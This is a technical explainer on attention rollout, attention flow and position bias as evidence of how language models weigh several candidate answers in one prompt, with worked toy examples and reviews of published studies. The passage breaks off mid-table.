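# Attention flow as evidence of how language models handle several candidate items in one prompt

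## What does attention over several items measure?

Language models often have to choose among several texts, called candidate items, in a single prompt. For example, a judge model may pick the best of three answers to a question, a model in a search system may rank twenty documents, and an agent may pick one tool from a list. Attention-flow analysis is a family of methods for studying how the model handled those items. It uses attention weights, numbers that the model computes while it processes the prompt and that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to a later one. The analyst starts at the point where the model is about to write its choice, traces the weights back to the items, and treats the pattern as evidence about which items the model used. Some analysts also treat it as evidence that the model compared them.

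A short prompt is enough to show how attention over several items works. It starts with the question "Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden one in the same room?" and then lists three candidate answers.

- A: Metal is colder than wood.
- B: The two are equally warm, but metal draws away body heat faster.
- C: Wood gives off a little heat itself.

The prompt ends with a request to name the best answer, and the model replies with one letter. The last token before that letter is the answer position.

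### From text to attention weights

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, the transformer, with vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers.

Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) writes the stream after a layer as the sum of the stream before it, the output of a feed-forward network and the output of each attention head. At the answer position, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The choice in the spoon prompt depends on the logits of "A", "B" and "C".

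The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so the text of answer B can affect the final letter only through attention. This is a good reason to look at attention weights.

A head works as follows. At every position it computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head multiplies the query at *i* with the key at each position it may look at, which yields one matching score per position. A softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Finally the head adds up the value vectors in proportion to those weights. In slightly simplified notation, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the output of one head as

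$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j\,W_O,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*, $v_j$ is the value vector at *j*, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that maps the result into the residual stream. A layer has many heads running in parallel (eight in the original transformer), each with its own learned matrices and attention weights.

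The condition $j\le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implement it by setting the matching scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero.

One problem with interpreting $a_{ij}$ alone is that the formula multiplies it by a value vector, and value vectors differ in length. A weight of 0.40 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.04, while a weight of 0.05 on a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.10, before $W_O$ rescales them. Ferrando and colleagues criticize raw weights for this reason and describe measures that use the length of the weighted vector instead.

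The other warning is that the vector at position *j* can hold more than the token at *j*. In the lowest layer, the vector at a token of answer B represents that token. Higher up, it also holds information from other tokens, which the residual stream accumulates through every attention layer below, as *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) explains. A head in layer 20 that attends to B's last token may be picking up B's content, the question's content, or something that B's tokens gathered from A. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) measured how quickly the link between a position and its original token weakens. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, blanked out each input token in turn, and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the first layer, the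 attention weights ranked the tokens much as the blanking test did, with an average rank correlation of 0.69. In the five layers above, the average correlation was between −0.11 and 0.29. The model was tiny and had no causal mask, so the exact figures will not carry over to a modern judge model. But the drop is caused by mixing across layers, and a modern model has many more layers.

### Which links an analyst can measure

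With the question first and the answers in order, the causal mask permits the following links in the spoon prompt.

| Tokens that attend | to the question | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | within itself | no | no | no |
| Answer A | yes | within itself | no | no |
| Answer B | yes | yes | within itself | no |
| Answer C | yes | yes | yes | within itself |
| Answer position | yes | yes | yes | yes |

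Most studies start with the bottom row of the attention matrix, which shows attention from the answer position to each item. This is a natural place to start because the model produces its answer letter at that position and can attend to all three items from there.

The link between the question and an item bears on whether the model related the answer to what the user asked. Its direction depends on the layout. In the spoon prompt, B comes after the question, so B's tokens can attend to the question but not the reverse. If the question came after the answers, the direction would reverse, and an analyst could measure how the question's tokens distribute their attention over A, B and C. Two studies that report "question-to-item attention" may therefore have measured attention in opposite directions.

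Item-to-item attention is attention from the tokens of one answer to the tokens of another. Under the ordinary causal mask, an answer can attend only to earlier answers, so C can attend to A and B, B can attend to A, and A can attend to neither. Some systems deliberately block this attention. *DuoLM* (2026), a recommendation system, packs a user's history and many candidates into one input and returns one score per candidate. Its mask lets each candidate attend to the history and to itself but not to other candidates. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a model that scores several responses in one pass and keeps the causal mask. It counts as an advantage that each response can attend to the ones before it, which it says lets the model contrast them implicitly.

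### The item attention share

An answer consists of many tokens, and a head assigns a weight to each. To get one number per item, the analyst adds them up. The item attention share of B, seen from answer position *t* in one head, is

$$S_t(B)=\sum_{j\in B} a_{tj}$$

Attention from item B to item A also starts from many tokens, so the usual step is to compute the share of each B token's attention that goes to A and average these shares.

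Suppose one head, at the answer position, puts 0.46 of its attention on the first token of the prompt, 0.08 on the rest of the question, 0.12 on A, 0.21 on B, 0.08 on C and 0.05 on the closing request. (These numbers are invented, but a large weight on the first token is common, and such a token is called an attention sink.) B gets 0.21 of the total attention, which is about half of the 0.41 that goes to the three items. "Half of the attention to the answers went to B" sounds much stronger than "a fifth of the attention went to B", though both describe the same head.

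The length of each item also affects the comparison. If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, A has 6 tokens and B has 14. B receives more attention in total, but A receives more per token (0.020 against 0.015). Neither measure is wrong. The sum is the share of the head's attention that went to the whole item, and the average is how densely the head attended to it. But an analyst who reports only one of them decides which item ranks first in this example. The result also depends on smaller decisions, such as whether the label "B:" and the line break after the answer count as part of the item.

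All of this concerns one head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 attention shares for B at the answer position. Averaging them makes the results easier to chart, but it can hide the few heads that select an item, because hundreds of others do something else.

### Read, affected, compared

If B's share is high in a sensible version of the measurement, the most modest conclusion is that the model read B, meaning that information from B's tokens reached the answer position. Softmax gives every visible position a weight above zero, so in a trivial sense the model reads every item in every prompt. The conclusion is therefore useful only if it means that B received a larger share than an irrelevant text of the same length would have received in the same place. A low share does not show that the model ignored B, because B's content may pass to the tokens of the closing request in an early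 layer and from there to the answer position. Ferrando and colleagues describe such two-step routes, in which one head uses the output of another, as virtual attention heads.

B affected the choice if the model would have named another letter, or at least shifted its probabilities, had B been different or had information from B been blocked from reaching the answer position. Attention weights do not contain this information. For example, a head could put half its weight on B, and the vector it retrieves from B could raise the logits of "A", "B" and "C" by the same amount. The relative probabilities of the three letters would then stay the same, and so would the choice.

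Results on long lists suggest that attention and choice can differ in practice. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with 80 candidate answers and recorded where the attention went and which positions the models picked. Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list, while Phi-4-mini gave markedly more to the later candidates. Yet both models picked disproportionately from the early part of the list. If attention shares translated directly into choices, Phi-4-mini would have favored later candidates. These distributions cover many prompts, so attention could still track the choice within a single prompt, but they show that a model's position preferences can't be inferred directly from how it distributes attention over the list.

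An analyst can test whether B affects the output by intervening and measuring how the output changes. They can rewrite B and run the model again, block the attention links from the answer position to B's tokens (attention knockout), or replace an internal state with the corresponding state from a run on another prompt (activation patching).

Comparison requires still more, and the word is ambiguous. In a weak sense, every choice among three letters involves a comparison, because the model produces three logits and the highest one determines the answer. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether one candidate's score can depend on the others. Under independent scoring, the model computes B's score from the question and B alone, while under interacting scoring the content of A and C can change that score.

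They illustrate the difference with medians. Asked for the median of 2, 5 and 8, a model should choose 5. If a 1 replaces the 8, the right choice becomes 2, although the 2 and the 5 haven't changed. A model that scores each number separately gives 2 and 5 the same scores in both lists, so it ranks them the same way and must get at least one list wrong. A model that gets both right must therefore have used the rest of the list.

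The spoon prompt has no such feature. Answer B is the best of the three because it is correct, and a model could find that out by grading each answer separately and reporting the one with the highest grade. B would then have decisively affected the choice without being compared with A in Li and colleagues' sense. So a correct choice and a high share for B are not evidence of comparison, and many everyday judging tasks may not involve any.

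Attention from item B's tokens to item A shows that B's tokens had access to A, but not that the model used that access. Li and colleagues tested a scoring module that let separately encoded candidates attend to one another, and compared it with a module of about the same size that did not. On one benchmark of choosing the right function for a request, accuracy was 91.02% with this attention and 91.14% without it. The attention was added on top of the language model rather than inside it, so the result is only weak evidence about how a model handles an ordinary prompt. It is still a clear counterexample to the inference in *You Only Judge Once* that a model contrasts items because they can attend to one another.

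Blocking attention between items gives better evidence than observing it. In *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attention between four candidate answers in a prompt was crucial for judge models to keep their original selections. Information passing between the candidates therefore affects the choice, but it is harder to say whether the model uses it to compare them. When candidate B's tokens can't attend to candidate A, the model processes B without a rival answer to compare it with, but also without relevant text that may have helped the model interpret B. To separate these effects, an experiment has to change the relation between A and B, as the median lists do, and check that the choice changes as the new relation requires.

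### What "attention flow" refers to

The name "attention flow" is also confusing because two works from 2020 use it for different things. Abnar and Zuidema use it for a calculation that gives a number for each input token. They treat the network as a system of pipes, with attention weights as capacities, and compute the maximum flow between a position in a higher layer and the input token.

In *Attention Flows*, DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020) built a tool for visualising attention in BERT, a model that classifies text and in which every token can attend to every other. The tool starts from the special token whose final vector determines the class. It finds the tokens to which this one attends strongly in the last layer, then the tokens to which those attend in the layer before, and so on down. It draws the result as concentric rings with the classification at the centre, and users can compare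 a model before and after fine-tuning side by side. The tool does not calculate maximum flow. DeRose, Wang and Berger interpret an entry in the attention matrix as the importance of one token to another, but the entry cannot guarantee this because value vectors vary in length. In their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) mention both works in the same short passage, where they caution that attention scores may fail to identify explanations.

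In loose usage, "attention flows from the verdict to answer B" means only that somebody added up the attention weights between two parts of a prompt. The result is an item attention share, usually from one layer or an average over several, and it involves no tracing through the network. It helps to keep "attention flow" for the maximum-flow number and "attention-flow analysis" for the whole family of methods. The maximum-flow version is the rarest, and Ferrando and colleagues note that researchers seldom use it because it takes so much computation.

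## How are attention rollout and attention flow computed?

A raw attention weight in an upper layer applies to a vector that already mixes information from several tokens. So if the answer position puts 0.60 of its last-layer attention on the position of answer C, much of the information it receives may have come from answer A.

Attention rollout and attention flow, both proposed by Abnar and Zuidema in 2020, are meant to undo the mixing of information between positions. Both trace the attention weights from the answer position down through each layer to the input, where each position still represents only one token. Much of their appeal is that they need only the attention weights from a single run.

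### The residual correction

The usual first step is to average the heads of a layer into one matrix $W$. Row *i* of $W$ holds the average weights from position *i*. This average still leaves out the residual stream, which carries each position's old content along with what attention adds. If $V_l$ stands for all the vectors after layer *l*, and one ignores everything in the next layer except attention, then

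$$V_{l+1}=V_l+WV_l=(W+I)V_l$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which passes each position's content on unchanged. The rows of $W+I$ sum to 2. Halving them brings the sum back to 1 and gives the corrected matrix

$$A=0.5W+0.5I$$

(The matrix $A$ is unrelated to answer A.) The formula assumes, for convenience and without measurement, that old and new content are equally important at every position in every layer. Like raw attention, it doesn't account for the size of the value vectors.

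### A two-layer example

A toy model with two layers and four tokens can show both calculations. Three of the tokens are the answers A, B and C, and the fourth, Q, is the answer position. The weights are invented and already include the correction.

| Corrected weights from | to A | to B | to C | to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
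| Layer 1, position C | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Layer 1, position Q | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Layer 2, position Q | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the raw weights, before the correction, the position of C puts half of its layer 1 attention on A. In layer 2, Q puts 0.6 of its attention on C and 0.1 each on A and B, so from layer 2 alone, C seems to get six times as much as A.

Rollout multiplies the corrected matrices of all *L* layers:

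$$R=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

The row of $R$ for the answer position contains one number per input token. Each number is a sum over all the routes from the answer position down to that token, and each route contributes the product of the weights along it. Four routes lead from Q to A, one through each position in the middle.

| Route from Q down to A | Layer-2 weight | Layer-1 weight | Product | Smaller of the two |
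|---|---|---|---|---|
| through A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| through B | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| through C | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| through Q | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.200 | 0.45 |

A's rollout score is therefore 0.200. The same sums give 0.125 for B and 0.255 for C, and the remaining 0.420 goes to Q's own token. The four scores add up to 1, so each is a share of the total. If an item has several tokens, the analyst can add their scores.

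Attention flow, the maximum-flow calculation, uses the last column. No pipe may carry more than its capacity and nothing may leak at the junctions, so a route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In this small network, the routes to any one token share no pipes, so the flow to each token is the sum of the capacities of the narrowest pipe on each route, which is 0.45 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.40 for C. In a deeper network, routes share pipes, so the analyst needs a maximum-flow algorithm to find the best way to divide the pipes' capacity among the routes.

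So rollout ranks C first, while flow ranks A first. Most of the disagreement comes from the route through C's position. A quarter of what that position holds came from A, so rollout credits A with a quarter of the 0.3 that Q takes from there. Flow credits A with 0.25, because the link from C's position to A has a capacity of 0.25 and the link above it can carry 0.3. This in effect assumes that C's position could have passed on almost nothing but A's content. When the analyst computes the flow to C, the assumption changes to favor C. Abnar and Zuidema therefore describe flow as the most that could have reached the upper layer from a token, while rollout follows the proportions exactly.

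The proportions themselves depend on the 0.5 in the correction. Without any residual correction, rollout on the raw weights gives A 0.50, C 0.22 and B 0.20. If one lets the weight on attention rise gradually from one half, A overtakes C at about 0.64. Nobody has to change the model, the prompt or the attention weights to get a different leading item by rollout. (A also profits in every version from standing first, since the causal mask lets every later position pass weight to it.)

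### What the calculations cost

For a model with *d* layers and a prompt of *n* tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the time complexity of rollout as O(*d*·*n*²) and of flow as O(*d*²·*n*⁴). The rollout figure matches tracing from a single position, which multiplies one row by one *n*-by-*n* matrix in each layer. Tracing every position at once takes on the order of *n*³ steps per layer with ordinary matrix multiplication.

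Doubling the prompt length multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. With 32 layers and 2,000 tokens, which is a short prompt for a list of twenty documents, the two expressions are about 130 million and 16 quadrillion. They describe worst-case growth and ignore constant factors, so they don't predict running time, but flow does take far more computation than rollout.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, timed the flow calculation on GPT-2, a twelve-layer model. With the prompt "My name is John, my profession is", it took between 1.4 and 2.1 seconds on a personal computer, depending on how many words the model had already added. For larger networks, they suggest skipping some inner layers, averaging several layers into one, or merging neighboring tokens into a single node. An analyst studying a list of candidates might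 naturally merge each item into one node, but would then have to choose how to combine the weights of its tokens into one capacity. The resulting flow would depend partly on that choice.

### How well the traces match token removal

The original evidence for both methods comes from Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer verb model, which correctly predicts whether a verb is singular or plural 96% of the time. For 2,000 test sentences, they ranked the tokens by each method and compared the rankings with two other measures of importance. One was their token-removal test, which blanks out each token in turn. The other was the input gradient, which estimates how much a tiny change in a token's vector would affect the output.

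| Score in the final layer | Correlation with token removal | Correlation with input gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Tracing clearly helped in this model, though the results varied considerably between sentences (the standard deviation for token removal was 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for flow). In the first layer, however, both traced scores reached only 0.32 on token removal, compared with 0.69 for raw attention. After one layer, the traced scores differ from the raw weights only through the residual correction, which halves every weight in the row and then adds a half to the position's weight on itself. This keeps the other tokens in the same order, so the drop must come from the new rank of the position's own token. An analyst who ranks candidate items can avoid this problem by leaving the answer position's own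 token out of the ranking.

In one example sentence, the subject was "article", but the plural noun "systems" was closer to the verb. The model correctly chose a singular verb, yet both methods gave relatively high scores to both nouns. An item in a list could likewise score high even if the model doesn't choose it. Abnar and Zuidema also gave BERT two sentences with a masked pronoun and two people it could refer to, which is closer to a choice among candidates. Rollout and flow both agreed with the model's choice of pronoun in "The author talked to Sara about [his or her] book", but only flow did in "Mary convinced John of [his or her] love". Two examples are too few to show much for or against either method.

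The correlations were much weaker for the other model, a DistilBERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On 100 samples, raw attention, rollout and flow all had a correlation of about 0.1 with input gradients. These experiments are therefore mainly of historical interest, because the only clear success came from the verb model, where a single noun usually determines the answer.

Metzger and colleagues found a case where attention flow pointed to the wrong word. RoBERTa, another text classifier, gave "John is a good killer" a 0.89 probability of being negative. Adding only a smiling emoji lowered the probability to 0.10 and changed the label to positive. Excluding special tokens, the largest flow in the new sentence still went to "killer", and the flow to the emoji was low. When they computed flow for each head separately, they found heads whose flow went entirely to the emoji,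 so averaging the heads had probably hidden the connection.

### Can the flow be divided among the items?

An analyst who has flows of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.40 might convert them to percentages and report that A got 41% of the flow. This seemed justified for a while because Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, claimed to prove that attention flows are Shapley values.

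The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint payoff among several players. A player's share is the amount they add to the payoff when they join, averaged over all possible orders in which the players could join one at a time. The shares add up to the whole payoff, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and two players who always add the same amount get equal shares. These properties are attractive for an explanation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky pointed out that one could also treat a group of tokens as one player, so each answer in a list could be a player with its own share.

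In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof, the players are tokens in the same layer, and a group's payoff is the flow that can pass through its members. Because tokens in the same layer have no links to one another, they concluded that blocking one doesn't change the flow through the others, and that a token therefore always adds exactly its own flow, regardless of which tokens joined the group before it. They also argued that raw attention weights and rollout scores cannot be Shapley values except in degenerate cases, assuming that the attention to an absent token goes to the remaining tokens.

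Metzger and colleagues showed that the step about blocking is wrong. Two tokens with no link between them can still depend on the same limited link in a higher layer. In their counterexample, a position in the next layer gives each of two tokens a weight of 0.5 but receives a weight of only 0.5 from above. The flow is therefore 0.5 whether one token or both are included, so whichever token joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.25. An algorithm that computes the flow once may send all of it through one token and none through the other, even though both have the same weights.

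The original proof contains a partial defense, which is that the flow is calculated only once, on the complete network. If a group's payoff is the sum of the flow its members carried in that calculation, each token does add a fixed amount and the theorem holds. But when there is more than one maximum flow, the payoff depends on which one the algorithm finds. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) made this objection in *Generalized Attention Flow* and reported that multiple maximum flows are common in practice.

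The toy model has such a tie. The largest possible flow to all three answers together is 0.70, because 0.05 can pass through A's position, 0.05 through B's, 0.30 through C's and 0.30 through Q's. One maximum flow delivers 0.15 to A, 0.15 to B and 0.40 to C, so C leads. Another, on the same weights, delivers 0.45 to A, 0.15 to B and 0.10 to C, so A leads.

Metzger and colleagues repaired the theorem by computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. By definition, each token then adds its own flow to the payoff of any group, so that flow is its Shapley value. They rightly call this correspondence trivial, since the same definition would make the word counts of the three answers Shapley values too. The repair does make the numbers reproducible, because the size of a maximum flow is unique even when its route isn't.

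The separate flows in the toy model add up to 1.10, although the weights leaving Q add up to 1 and only 0.70 can reach the three answers together. The total is too high because each calculation uses the high-capacity connection from Q to C's position for its own item. The flows are therefore not parts of a whole, and "A got 41% of the flow" doesn't describe a flow the network could carry. The analyst can say that A could have received more than C if each had had the network to itself.

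The 0.70 can be divided into shares that add up to it by computing the maximum flow to every group of answers (seven groups here) and averaging the flow each answer adds over all six orders in which the answers can be added. This gives 0.29 to A, 0.17 to B and 0.24 to C. With twenty documents, there are more than a million groups, and each needs its own maximum-flow calculation.

The fix by Azarkhalili and Libbrecht takes less computation. They add a small penalty, a logarithmic barrier, that rises steeply as the flow in a pipe approaches its capacity. With the penalty, only one flow is optimal, and they prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. The penalty is a convention, though, since it selects one of several flows that the attention weights allow equally well. They also tried capacities that include gradients of the output with respect to the attention weights, so that the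 scores take the model's prediction into account. One variant of their method did better than existing attribution methods in most of their tests, which used text classification and models without a causal mask.

Adding flows is also a problem within a single item. An answer of forty tokens has forty separate flows, and summing them counts the capacity of the same edges repeatedly and favors long answers. The sound procedure is to connect all the answer's tokens to one common end point and compute a single flow, which the construction by Metzger and colleagues allows.

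Even a correct division would divide only the flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that their payoff is the total flow through a layer and does not reflect whether the prediction is correct.

### Rollout in generative models

Most of this work used models in which every token can attend to every other. Judge models and rankers usually generate text under a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would need a further normalization in models with such a mask. In *AtMan*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) compared rollout with their own method on generative models. Rollout only reads the attention weights, whereas AtMan intervenes on the model. It reduces the attention scores for one token at a time, in all heads and layers, and records how much worse the model then predicts the answer.

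The language test used SQuAD, a collection of paragraphs and questions in which people have marked the words that answer each question. Deiseroth and colleagues adapted rollout by appending the answer to the prompt and tracing the attention from the answer's tokens. They measured precision, the proportion of the total score that fell on the marked words, and recall, the average score of the marked words relative to the highest-scoring token. On a scale of 0 to 100, rollout reached a precision of 23.1 and a recall of 53.4, while AtMan reached 73.7 and 93.4.

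Rollout's 23.1 is poor but it isn't noise. The marked answers were 3.4 tokens long on average, in paragraphs of about 153 tokens, so a method that gave every token the same score would have a precision of only about 2. (Its recall would be a perfect 100, so recall means little by itself in this test.)

Rollout did worse in the test with pictures. The model had to name what a picture showed, and the marked object covered 56% of the picture on average, so spreading the score evenly would give a precision of 56. Rollout's precision was 43.6 and its recall was 1.3. Much of its score fell on the last two patches of the picture, possibly because of the causal mask. Removing the final patch improved the results, but rollout then gave no information about that patch.

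These results need some care because the marks show where people find the answer, which may not be where the model found it, and because the team that adapted rollout had a rival method. A better adaptation might perform better, but any version that uses attention weights alone would, like the raw weights, still take no account of the model's output. Deiseroth and colleagues did not run attention flow because they judged it too computationally demanding for large language models.

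### What depth does to rollout

Two studies from 2026 identify a problem that gets worse as models get deeper. Every row of a corrected matrix is a set of weights that sum to 1, so each further layer turns a position's trace into an average of other positions' traces. After enough averaging, all positions may end up with nearly the same trace. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which compares the two most different rows of the rollout matrix:

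$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij}-R_{kj}|$$

The coefficient is 1 if some two positions draw on entirely different tokens and 0 if all the rows are identical.

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers of different depths to predict people's age from 72 medical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient of the rollout, averaged over the test data, was 0.17 in models with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 layers and 0.0000015 with 20 layers. But the models explained about 69% of the variance in age at each of these depths. In the rollout of the deepest models, every position therefore draws on almost the same mixture of inputs.

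They also give an upper limit for the coefficient in terms of the raw attention matrices $W_l$ of the *L* layers:

$$\kappa(R)\le\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1+\kappa(W_l)}{2}$$

If the raw coefficient is 0.5 in every layer, each layer multiplies the limit by 0.75, and after 32 layers it is about 0.0001. The limit doesn't prove that rollout collapses in every deep model, because the raw coefficients can be close to 1. The residual correction also slows the collapse. Since every position keeps at least half of its own content, a single layer can't reduce the coefficient much below 0.5 when there are many tokens.

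A collapsed rollout can still favor some inputs over others. In the trained models, the common mixture was clearly more uneven than in models with random weights. But the mixture had little to do with what drove the predictions. Across all 72 measurements, the rollout ranking had a correlation near zero with the ranking from a gradient-based attribution method, although the two shared between half and about three quarters of their top six inputs. Biccari and colleagues conclude that rollout describes how attention spreads through a network but should not be treated as a faithful explanation of its output.

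Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, found the same near-collapse in an image model, the 24-layer version of DINOv2. Averaged over 512 images, its rollout had a coefficient of 0.0022. If tokens mixed as rollout describes, all patches of an image would end up with almost the same representation. Yet people use these representations to outline objects and estimate depth pixel by pixel, which would be impossible if the patches were interchangeable. Rola concludes that the parts of the network that rollout omits must keep the patches distinct. These include the value projections, the feed-forward networks, the normalization steps and the true weight of the residual stream, which DINOv2 learns and rollout sets to one half.

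Both studies report the coefficient of an average over many inputs. Averaging can only lower the coefficient, so the figures overstate the collapse for a single input. The effect is still strong in DINOv2, where Rola calculated the upper limit separately for each image and found a mean of 0.065.

Rola also found that the estimate for a single layer is exact if, for some pair of positions with the most different rows, each attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. After Rola set aside the special tokens, this condition held for all but 10 of 24,576 image-layer combinations across the three sizes of DINOv2. The limit for the whole network was still five to thirty times too high, because multiplying the matrices and averaging over images reduce the differences between rows further than the layer-by-layer estimates imply. A low limit is therefore good evidence of collapse,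 but collapse can also occur when the limit is high.

Neither study covers a language model with a causal mask. Rola left such models out because their first token can attend only to itself, so its row in the matrix is always 1 followed by zeros, and the coefficient mostly reflects how much the other tokens attend to the first few positions. The rows of such a model can therefore become equal only if all the weight ends up on the first token. The toy model already shows this tendency when a second copy of layer 1 is inserted. The rollout scores become 0.343 for A, 0.155 for B and 0.208 for C, so A, which was behind C with two layers, is well ahead with three.

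If rollout nearly collapses on a prompt that lists candidates, the rollout from the answer position will hardly differ from that of any other late position in the prompt. An analyst can easily check for this by repeating the trace from a few tokens of the closing request that have no bearing on the choice. If the items come out in the same order with nearly the same scores, the trace reflects how attention spreads through the whole prompt and isn't evidence about the choice.

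## How much of the pattern comes from an item's position and format?

An attention trace can favor one item even if the items' content has no effect on the attention weights. This happens, for example, in a model that spreads its attention evenly over every position the causal mask allows, when the prompt consists of three one-token items and the analyst traces two layers down from the third item's position without a residual correction.

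Suppose three items occupy one position each in a two-layer model, and each position divides its attention equally among itself and any earlier positions. The raw weights from position 3 are then 1/3 for every item. Rollout from position 3 gives the first item 0.61, the sum of 1/3 through its own position, 1/6 through the second and 1/9 through the third. The second item gets 0.28 and the third 0.11. The maximum flows are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Both methods put the first item well ahead purely because of the causal mask.

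### Normalizing for the causal mask

Because of this bias toward the initial tokens, Abnar and Zuidema advised a further normalization for models with a causal mask. It would be based on the receptive field of attention, meaning the positions each token can attend to, but they gave no formula.

Metzger and colleagues proposed a criterion for flow, which they call positional independence. If every link in the network has capacity *c*, the flow from any input token to the answer position should also be *c*. In the three-item network, equal capacities instead give flows of 3*c*, 2*c* and *c*, because an input token can send flow through its own position and every later one. Dividing these flows by 3, 2 and 1 satisfies the criterion. Dividing the flows of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 by the same numbers gives 1/3 for each item, which is the right result for a model that ignores content.

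The formula that Metzger and colleagues print does not meet their criterion. For an input token at position *m* and a predicted token at position *n*, with *O* tokens in total, it divides the flow by 1 + (*O* − (*n* − *m*)) − *m*. The two *m*'s cancel, leaving 1 + *O* − *n*, which is the same for every item in a prompt, so the first item still has three times the flow of the third. Dividing by *n* − *m*, the number of positions from the item's token to the answer position, would meet the criterion. For items of several tokens, an analyst can rerun the flow calculation with uniform attention and divide the original flow by the result.

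The two papers also describe the direction of the bias differently. Abnar and Zuidema describe a bias toward the initial tokens, while Metzger and colleagues describe one toward tokens that the model predicted later, since these have more incoming links. Both descriptions are correct, but for different comparisons. If the answer position is fixed, the flows from successive input tokens are 3*c*, 2*c* and *c*, so the earliest token has the largest flow. The flows from the first token to positions 1, 2 and 3 are *c*, 2*c* and 3*c*, so the latest position receives the most when the input token is fixed. This second comparison is relevant when following the flow through successive words of a generated text. Comparing items in a list means fixing the answer position, so there the bias favors early items.

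Metzger and colleagues also found that the first token contributed most to the flow in GPT-2 and DialoGPT, whatever the input was. They suggested that DialoGPT may have learned this from Reddit, where many conversations consist of very short sentences. That may be part of the explanation, but the first token also contributes most in the uniform model, which has learned nothing.

### Why the ends of a prompt come out ahead

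The drift toward the start doesn't depend on uniform attention. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved it for networks that consist only of causal attention layers, with no residual stream and no position encoding. Since softmax weights are never exactly zero, every layer moves some weight toward the start, and weight that reaches the first token stays there. After *t* layers, the accumulated share of the token at position *j* is at most

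$$C\,(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon)^t$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive constants. The share of every token but the first therefore shrinks toward zero. Letting tokens attend only to a window of recent tokens slows this down without stopping it.

Position encodings, which make attention depend on token position, counteract the mask's bias toward early tokens. ALiBi, for example, lowers the matching score by a fixed amount *m* for each token of distance. This favors recent tokens within one layer, but the mask's effect accumulates over layers. Wu and colleagues estimate that after $t$ layers, the accumulated attention peaks $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. With *m* = 0.1, that is about 95 tokens after 10 layers and 304 after 32. The estimate is rough because it ignores constant factors, but it implies that depth alone can change which item in a list ranks first in a rollout.

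They also trained small networks to retrieve the label of a matching item from a list of eight. In the test lists, the same item appeared at two positions, and only one of its labels counted as correct. They swapped which position was correct to see which one the network was biased toward. Although the training data had no positional bias, deeper networks were more biased toward earlier positions. The U-shaped pattern known as "lost in the middle", in which models use information best at the beginning and end of a prompt, appeared only when the training data was biased toward both ends.

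Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, give more of the credit for the U shape to architecture. Large models don't collapse onto the first token as the attention-only theory predicts, and they explain this by the residual stream. In place of rollout's fixed weight of one half on attention, they measure the weight in each layer from the size of the attention output and of the residual stream before and after it:

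$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert+\lVert \mathrm{Attn}(X^{(t-1)})\rVert-\lVert X^{(t-1)}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert}$$

The corrected matrix for the layer is $(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_t A$, where $A$ is the matrix of attention weights. The uniform three-item model shows how much the result depends on $\lambda$.

| Layers | Weight on attention (λ) | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
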